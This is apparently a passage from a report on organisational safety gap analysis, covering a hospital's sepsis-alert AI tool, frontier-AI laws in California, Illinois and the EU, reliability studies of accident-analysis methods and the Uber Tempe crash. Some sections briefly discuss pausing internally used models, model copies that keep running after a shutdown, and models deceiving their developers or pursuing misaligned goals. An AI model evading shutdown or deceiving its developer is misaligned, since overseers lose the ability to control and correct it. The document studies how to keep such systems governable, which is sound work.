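The evidence that the approach works is only modest. Leveson cites a trial by Dokas and colleagues, who used a related method at a drinking water plant and found 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant was not already using. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. The trial suggests that the method finds signs experienced people had overlooked, but not that watching them prevents accidents.

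### Recommendations for the five gaps

The table gives one recommendation for each gap. For G3, it shows the vendor's half of the work, because the informatics team's half is in the earlier table.

| | Addressed to | Action and the information it needs | Time limit | Assumption | Leading indicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Hospital | The informatics team tests each update on three months of stored records and can refuse to install it | Ten working days after the vendor's notice | Stored records resemble current patients | Weekly sensitivity after an update falls below the test result |
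| G2 | Hospital | A named board member receives complaints about the AI committee and can put them on the board's agenda | A reply within 14 days | Staff know about this route | Fewer than eight in ten nurses can name it when asked |
| G3 | Vendor | Send the informatics team a list of all warnings | The day after each week ends | The list is complete | Spot checks find warnings on nurses' phones that the list omits |
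| G4 | Hospital | The senior doctor on duty can suspend the tool after a report from nurses or the informatics team | Two hours to decide, one to switch off | Doctors are willing to use this power | Decisions in practice drills start to take longer than two hours |
| G5 | Hospital | The officer who reports faulty equipment reviews each missed patient and reports possible device failures to the vendor and the FDA | Two working days for the vendor; the legal limit for the FDA | Staff recognise a missing warning as a possible failure | A growing share of missed patients have no incident report |

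The test for G1 needs the vendor's help because the tool runs on the vendor's servers. Three months of records contain about 150 sepsis patients, and the present version would warn about 105 of them. An update as bad as April's would warn about only 45, so the team would almost certainly notice the drop. The AI committee would set a stricter limit, for example by rejecting any update that misses more than five additional patients. The team can't learn from old records how nurses will respond to the new version's warnings, which is one reason to keep monitoring after installation.

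G3 and G4 together determine how long an undetected fault lasts. If a fault starts at the beginning of a week, the team needs seven days of data and two more for the diagnoses. The doctor and the engineer then need up to three hours. In nine days, a fault like April's would cause the tool to miss six more patients than usual. That is far fewer than the 21 under the old arrangement, but one more than the hospital was willing to accept. In about one week in eight, the count would not reach seven and the fault would continue. This is the main argument for testing updates before installation. Testing won't catch faults with other causes, such as a change in record-keeping, so for those the hospital has to pay for more frequent counts or accept a higher limit.

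For G2, the board also has to tell staff on the general complaints line to send complaints about the AI committee to the board member, not to the committee.

G5 also calls for a recommendation that the FDA tell hospitals explicitly that a missing warning may be a reportable device failure. The hospital can only ask for this, so it should report missing warnings without waiting for an answer. It has more influence over the vendor. If the vendor refuses to share its list before the contract comes up for renewal, the hospital can decline to install updates until then, though it would also miss any fixes they contain.

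### Redoing the map

A new control can create a new hazard. The collision-avoidance system in aircraft could distract pilots during take-off with instructions to climb or descend, so its designers let pilots turn those instructions off. As Leveson and Thomas point out, somebody then had to make sure that pilots used this setting only when they were supposed to. The analyst therefore needs to go through the responsibility map again after writing recommendations.

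| | New owner | Other contributors | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2: monitoring after launch | Informatics team | Vendor sends its list of warnings | Extra work every week |
| R3: power to suspend | Senior doctor on duty | AI committee; on-call engineer | Two parties can give conflicting orders |
| R5: re-checking of updates | Informatics team | Vendor tests on its own data; AI committee sets the limit | Each may rely on the other's test; urgent repairs arrive later |
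| R6: reports of harm | Equipment officer | Ward clinicians; informatics team | About 15 missed patients to review each month |
| R7: complaints about the committee | Named board member | Complaints line | None found |
| R8: care during outages | Ward clinicians (unchanged) | Informatics team; board; accreditor | Suspensions may last for weeks |

The conflict in R3 would arise if a doctor suspended the tool on a Friday night and the committee's chair ordered it restarted the next morning. The hospital can prevent this with a rule that either the doctor or the committee may suspend the tool, but only the committee may restart it, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone. OpenAI's restart on 7 July showed the need for such a rule.

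R5 now has an overlap like the one in Walkerton, Canada, where bacteria contaminated the water supply. Leveson reports that a local utility and two government ministries were all responsible for following up on inspection reports. The local health office assumed the environment ministry was doing it, but the ministry had lost part of its budget and was not. The sepsis vendor might similarly test less thoroughly once it knows the hospital tests too. The contract should therefore specify what each side tests and require the vendor to send its results with every update.

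Testing also delays repairs. If an update fixes a dangerous fault, ten working days is too long to keep running the old version. The doctor on duty should suspend the tool until the test is complete, because the wards already have a way of working without it. However, R8 passed on the evidence of two outages that each lasted a day or less. Nurses may not be able to check every patient every four hours for two weeks, so the hospital should try a longer drill before relying on this procedure.

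The remaining problem is workload. If the weekly count takes four hours and each of the two yearly tests takes 40, the informatics team has about 290 extra hours of work a year. Reviewing 15 missed patients a month at half an hour each adds 90 hours for the equipment officer. The total is about a fifth of a full-time job. Without extra staff, the informatics team might take the time from training, and R4, which now passes, could become the next gap. The recommendation to the board should include funding for these hours.

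### Laws that could carry a recommendation to an AI developer

The hospital can write its remedies into contracts and committee charters, but outside analysts need a law to bind an AI developer. Carlucci and colleagues could not identify who carries out a pause. A complete recommendation for closing that gap might be that the chief executive names an officer who can pause any model in internal use, receives serious alerts directly, decides within 30 minutes and approves every restart. This assumes that the officer knows where all copies of a model are running. The leading indicator would be copies that keep running after a practice shutdown.

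California's SB 53 could help put part of this into practice. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), most of its duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they respond to critical safety incidents and how their internal governance ensures that staff apply the framework. The framework could also set out the officer's powers, but the law doesn't require a company to name an officer.

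SB 53 also creates feedback to the state. Companies must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law defines such incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident counts only if it causes catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) or if the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of such harm. The break-in at Hugging Face may not have met this definition. If it didn't, the law would not have required a report to the state, even though this kind of event best shows whether a developer can stop its agents.

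An analysis for the California Legislature lists two amendments that weakened the bill. One removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, so outside analysts can't see them. The other reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is a weak incentive because it is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law closely resembles those of California and New York but adds stronger duties on internal whistleblower reporting. It also requires a yearly independent audit, which has no equivalent in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as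 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

The audit is the best legal means of carrying out the recommendation about a pause. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires the auditor to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to implement them. An auditor could therefore ask who can pause a model, and could examine the last time someone did. The auditor sees unredacted documents and the public gets a redacted report, an arrangement much like the two-tier disclosure that Carlucci and colleagues proposed.

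However, the auditor mainly checks whether the company complies with the law and with a framework it wrote itself. If the framework has no rule about restarts, the company can restart a dangerous model without approval and still pass, so the audit has the same limitation as any compliance gap analysis. The bill also lets the company choose and pay its auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor recommends improvements when the company has departed from the requirements, but the audit provisions don't oblige the company to adopt them. Latham & Watkins report that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

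SB 315 also creates an overlap with California's law. The Senate's version gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which it defines as narrowly as California does. Both states may therefore receive the same report, and each could leave the investigation to the other, as the authorities did in Walkerton. Federal rules might eventually replace some of this reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois can designate federal requirements as equivalent, so that a company satisfies state law by meeting them. An analyst would then have to trace the requirements again to see whether a federal body actually does the work.

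The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop an AI system or put their name on it, and deployers, who use it in their work. For uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, providers must manage risks, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk. These duties cover much of what the hospital lacked in G3, G4 and G5, although the Act would not apply to a hospital in the United States.

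The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, however. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Until then, a deployer in the EU has to get the same commitments through its contract with the provider. The high-risk duties also do little to support the recommendation about a pause, because an AI developer's use of agents to write its own code is not generally a high-risk use. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act does not require them to name a person who can pause a model.

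## How complete and repeatable the findings are

The hospital's recommendations depend on the analyst's list of gaps, which may omit an important one. Another analyst with the same documents might have written a different list. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other people using their sources would plausibly have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which let others check an analyst's judgements but don't remove the need for judgement.

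Researchers have measured how complete and repeatable the findings of similar methods are, but not those of gap analysis itself. The closest tests are of STPA and of CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), which applies STAMP to a past accident.

### Agreement between analysts

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) compared CAST with two other ways of explaining accidents. AcciMap sorts causes by level, from equipment up to government, and draws links between them. AcciNet starts from a network of the tasks people and machines perform. Thirty people who work in safety or a related field used all three methods to analyse a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, and did so again four weeks later.

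For CAST, the researchers gave participants a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links, and a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the crash. Participants matched each factor to a link and then classified what had gone wrong there. The researchers scored the agreement between any two analyses as follows:

*score = (H × C − F × M) ÷ √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))*

H is the number of matches found in both analyses, F is the number found only in the first, M is the number found only in the second, and C is the number of possible matches found in neither. Identical analyses score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

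Suppose two analysts put nine of the 17 factors on the same link and disagree about the other eight. There are 17 × 14 = 238 possible matches, so H is 9, F and M are both 8, and C is 213. The score is 0.49, which is also what CAST achieved between analysts in the study. (The real score covers the classification task as well.)

| Method | Different analysts | Same analyst, four weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
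| CAST | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| AcciMap | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| AcciNet | 0.34 | 0.48 |

CAST had the highest agreement between analysts, but all of these scores are well below 0.8, which the researchers call a strong correlation. People using CAST agreed with their own earlier work no better than with one another's. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the scores between analysts come from only ten of the more experienced participants. Still, if firm differences of opinion had caused the disagreement, each person should have been consistent over time, so unclear categories are a more likely cause. On average, participants repeated 66 percent of their own matches but only 43 percent of their classifications.

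Gap analysis may have the same weakness. One analyst might classify the hospital's unreported sepsis cases (G5) as missing feedback, and another as a requirement that nobody is fully responsible for. The difference matters little if both notice that the reports never reach the vendor, but it matters more if someone compares hospitals by the number of findings of each type.

The participants had an easier task than a gap analyst does, because they did not have to draw the control structure or find the contributing factors. The researchers expect that agreement would have been lower if they had. The study also did not test how well people write safety requirements, which the findings at NASA depended on. However, the participants worked alone for an hour per method after brief training, and only two of the 30 rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high. A team with several weeks and access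 to staff might agree more often.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* summarises two smaller studies, which suggest that results also depend on the method and on the level of the organisation. Goncalves Filho, Jun and Waterson compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Analysts using STAMP shared 65 percent of their causes, against 38 percent for AcciMap, but the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8 percent. Igene, Johnson and Long had three teams apply AcciMap to a healthcare case, and the teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links between causes. The teams identified causes close to the front line more consistently than causes higher in the organisation, where gap analysis mostly focuses.

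### Whether the methods find the right risks

Two analysts can agree on a list that leaves out the most important gap, so researchers usually test completeness by comparing participants' findings with a list prepared by experts. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors*, made this comparison for STPA and two other methods of finding risks before an accident. Participants using STPA found the most risks, but its accuracy was weak to moderate, and none of the three methods did significantly better than the others. Hulme, Stanton and Walker, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, tested CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet in a similar way and judged their validity unsatisfactory.

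A longer list of risks is not necessarily a better one, so the MIT group's list of 250 risks at NASA may not be better than the agency's own list of 100.

However, an expert list is only another analysis. If a participant names a real danger that the experts overlooked, it counts as a false alarm. These scores therefore measure how closely trained participants reproduce expert opinion, not how many of the risks would have led to accidents.

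STPA did better in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), which compared four methods on an imaginary workplace. It had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But each method was used by only one analyst, a different person each time, so STPA's result could simply be because its analyst was the most capable of the four.

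The preference for STPA over older hazard analyses is based more on argument than on measurement. Carlucci and colleagues considered fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to failures of individual parts, and failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail. They rejected both because hazards can also come from interactions between working parts, and because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. This is a good reason to expect the older methods to miss organisational gaps, but it doesn't show how many gaps STPA would find.

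Results from technical systems may not carry over to organisations either. STPA has become popular with engineers working on automated driving, but Burton and McDermid (2023) wrote in *Closing the gaps* that, as far as they knew, those analyses had covered the technology and its human operators but not how either interacts with management and regulation. Engineers can often test a suspected fault in braking software by running the software, but a suspected fault in how a board supervises a committee is much harder to test, so errors in an organisational analysis can remain undetected for longer. Salmon, in *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, lists the lack of evidence on reliability and validity among the long-standing problems of the whole field.

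Some evidence supports combining the results of several analysts. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals using another risk method performed poorly against an expert analysis, but their combined results were significantly better. If each analyst has an even chance of noticing a gap, at least one of three working independently will notice it 87.5 percent of the time.

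*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that combining unreliable analyses produces more false alarms as well as more hits. For gap analysis, the extra false alarms seem acceptable because people can usually check a suspected gap, but there is no similar check for a gap that none of the analysts thought of. For example, if one analyst claims that nobody tests the sepsis tool's updates, an afternoon with the logs and the informatics team will probably settle it.

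### The Tempe crash as a check

A real accident is a different kind of test. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both the car and the organisations around it.

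The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second to avoid braking for false alarms, and it gave the operator no alert during that second. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

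The table lists the main organisational and design failings that the NTSB described and whether a responsibility map could have shown each one beforehand. The requirements follow the style of the hospital example.

| Failing | Requirement | Could a map have shown it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager; the head of operations had those duties | Someone independent of the test programme assesses its risks | Yes; the duty had an owner, but not an independent one |
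| Managers rarely looked at video of the operators | Someone confirms that operators watch the road | Only if the analyst asked for records |
| Uber reduced the crew from two operators to one | Someone assesses each change to the safeguards first | Probably, if the analyst had redone the map in autumn 2017 |
| Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it | The car brakes if the operator does not react | Yes, if the map included the car's own systems |
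| The software did not expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks | Operators' experience on the road reaches the software's designers | Perhaps |
| Arizona required no application or safety plan for tests with an operator in the car | A public body checks test plans before the tests begin | Yes, from public documents |
| The federal regulator invited safety self-assessments but did not require or approve them | A public body checks test plans before the tests begin | Yes, from public documents |

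Uber's video checks show how a duty can appear to be met without good evidence that it was. Uber banned phones, installed cameras facing the operators, and said that managers made random spot checks. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But Uber could not document how often managers checked, and it said they usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. An analyst could therefore infer little from the 18 cases about how many operators used their phones, and would have been wrong to take them as proof that the control worked. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the crash, who had received a performance reward a few months earlier.

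People at Uber also knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of a block. Training prepared operators for such crossings, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The software still did not treat such a crossing as a likely goal for a pedestrian. A map could have prompted someone to ask how operators' experience reached the designers, but finding the fault in the software would have taken a technical analysis.

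Uber's decision to drop the second operator shows most clearly why a map needs redoing after every change. Uber described it as an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and said a tablet had made this possible by simplifying how events were recorded. The change left one person to watch the road and use the tablet, and removed a colleague who might have noticed the phone. Because the Volvo's braking was also switched off, safety in an emergency depended largely on the attention of one person whom nobody regularly checked.

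### Allowing for hindsight

All the requirements in the table come from someone who knows how the accident happened. An analyst in 2017 would have written a longer list and found gaps that turned out not to matter. For example, Uber had no dedicated fatigue policy and tested operators for drugs only sporadically. Both are real gaps, but the NTSB ruled out operator fatigue and drug impairment as factors in the crash.

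Earlier incidents might have misled the analyst. Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Anyone reading those records would have had reason to worry about cars braking suddenly and unnecessarily, so delaying hard braking by a second may have looked like a safety measure.

The findings about government are the least affected by hindsight, because they rest on documents that anyone could have read before the crash. Arizona's 2015 order required only that someone, inside or outside the vehicle, direct its movement if necessary. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required companies testing cars with nobody inside to submit a written statement, but the state had no process for verifying it. Uber did not have to submit one because it had an operator in the car. Guidance from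 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) listed 12 safety topics that companies could address in a voluntary report, but gave them no way to assess whether their safety processes were adequate.

One accident can't show how often a map would have given useful warning. To find that out, researchers would have to map many companies in advance, seal the maps, and then compare the companies that had accidents with those that did not.

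Several of these duties have since changed hands. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department, put two people in each car again, installed a system that detects when an operator looks away, and kept Volvo's braking switched on. It later sold the division to another developer, Aurora, so an analyst can't use those arrangements to identify who holds the duties today. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated driving systems to submit safety assessments, a recommendation that NHTSA (2020) quoted in its reply the following March. In 2021, NHTSA began requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These reports give the regulator feedback after a crash, but they don't provide a check on test plans beforehand. For a test programme running in 2026, the analyst has to trace the federal and state duties again from the current rules.

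### Breaking one link at a time

An alternative method called "broken links" starts from communication instead of requirements. The analyst draws a network of who passes what information to whom, removes each link in turn, and asks what would happen if that information did not arrive. The method is part of Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork, and was among the methods that Hulme and colleagues compared with STPA. They found no significant difference.

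In the hospital example, this method reveals a weakness that the responsibility map did not show. The requirement for safe care during outages (R8) passed, but that care depends on the informatics team's alert to the wards. Without that alert, nurses' phones stay silent, exactly as they would if no patient had sepsis, and nobody starts the manual checks. The hospital could deal with this by having the tool send each phone a regular signal that it is running, and by telling nurses what to do when the signal stops.

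Broken links has the opposite weakness, because an analyst can't remove a link that was never in the network. The missing route for complaints about the AI committee (G2) would not appear in a diagram of existing communication, so the analyst would never test it. One solution is to check every possible link. This is manageable for the hospital, whose eight controllers have 8 × 7 = 56 possible one-way links, but the generic AI developer's 15 controllers have 210, and each link may carry several kinds of information.

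Salmon, Baber and colleagues used broken links to study a hypothetical uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence. They combined it with "broken nodes", which removes parts of the system's work instead of messages. They sorted the risks they found into five groups: poor performance, goals that differ from people's, superintelligence, over-control, and enfeeblement. They thought existing defence procedures could manage most of the performance risks. But conventional safety management had never dealt with the risks from superintelligence or misaligned goals, and they called for new controls on developers, within the AI and in the wider system.

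The exercise shows that analysts can start before anyone has built the system, when changes are easier to make, but not that the list is right. The aircraft is imagined, so there are no logs to read or operators to interview, and the analysts' existing beliefs about advanced AI may influence the answers as much as the network does.

### Language models as analysts' aids

Language models can quickly list what could go wrong at every link, which is slow work for people. Carlucci and colleagues used one for their STPA, despite the risk of skewing the results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* suggested that language models could propose links between causes, but said that nobody had yet tested this. The effect on coverage is still unknown. A model might suggest gaps that people overlook, or it might produce many familiar scenarios that make a list look more complete than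 it is.

Agreement between runs would be a poor test of whether a model has found all the gaps, because the model could give similar answers each time and miss the same gap on every run. Running it three times would also help less than combining three people's lists, since the runs share the same training and probably many of the same omissions. If several teams of analysts rely on the same model, agreement between the teams becomes weaker evidence that their findings are complete.

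A better test would use organisations whose gaps are already known from internal records. One group of analysts would work with a model and another without, and the researchers would count the known gaps each group found and measure the time it spent on false alarms. The cases would have to be unpublished. The NTSB's report on Tempe, for example, has been public since 2019, so a model that appears to predict the missing safety department may only be reproducing the report.

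Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense for analysts to write their own list first and then ask the model for additions. They can record which findings came from the model and consult documents and staff to see how many are correct.

### Mistaking a pass for safety

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticise AI developers for "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", meaning audits and model documentation that nobody has shown to improve safety. Organisations can come to perform risk management for its own sake, whether or not it reduces risk. The paper gives an example of misplaced assurance from Boeing, which argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was acceptable because it had worked in a military aircraft. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

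This criticism also applies to gap analysis, although Kroll and colleagues aim it mainly at work on models and favour systems safety, the tradition that gap analysis belongs to. A hospital board that receives a table with "Pass" in several rows may conclude that the sepsis tool is safe, and spend less on monitoring it than it would have without the analysis. The weak to moderate scores in the validity studies make this more worrying.

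A simple calculation shows how little a clean result proves. Suppose there is an even chance that a hospital has one serious gap, and that a team has an even chance of finding it. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the gap exists falls only from 50 percent to 33 percent. (Both starting figures are invented.)

Gap analysis is much better at showing that something is missing than at showing that nothing is. When the analyst reports that nobody tests updates, the hospital can confirm this and fix it, whatever the method's average accuracy. Analysts can also make a pass harder to misread by stating the evidence behind it. For R8, the report would say that there were two outages of a day or less and that wards received the alert both times. A board member who reads this instead of just "Pass" has reason to ask what happens if an outage lasts a week or the alert fails.

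This reply works only where the readers want to find problems. A company that needs a favourable report for a customer or regulator has a reason to choose narrow requirements, examine few links and publish only the result. Kroll and colleagues recommend having senior safety staff and rewarding habitual critics inside the organisation. These people could challenge a narrow list of requirements, but the company would have to give them the authority to reopen an analysis it had already passed.
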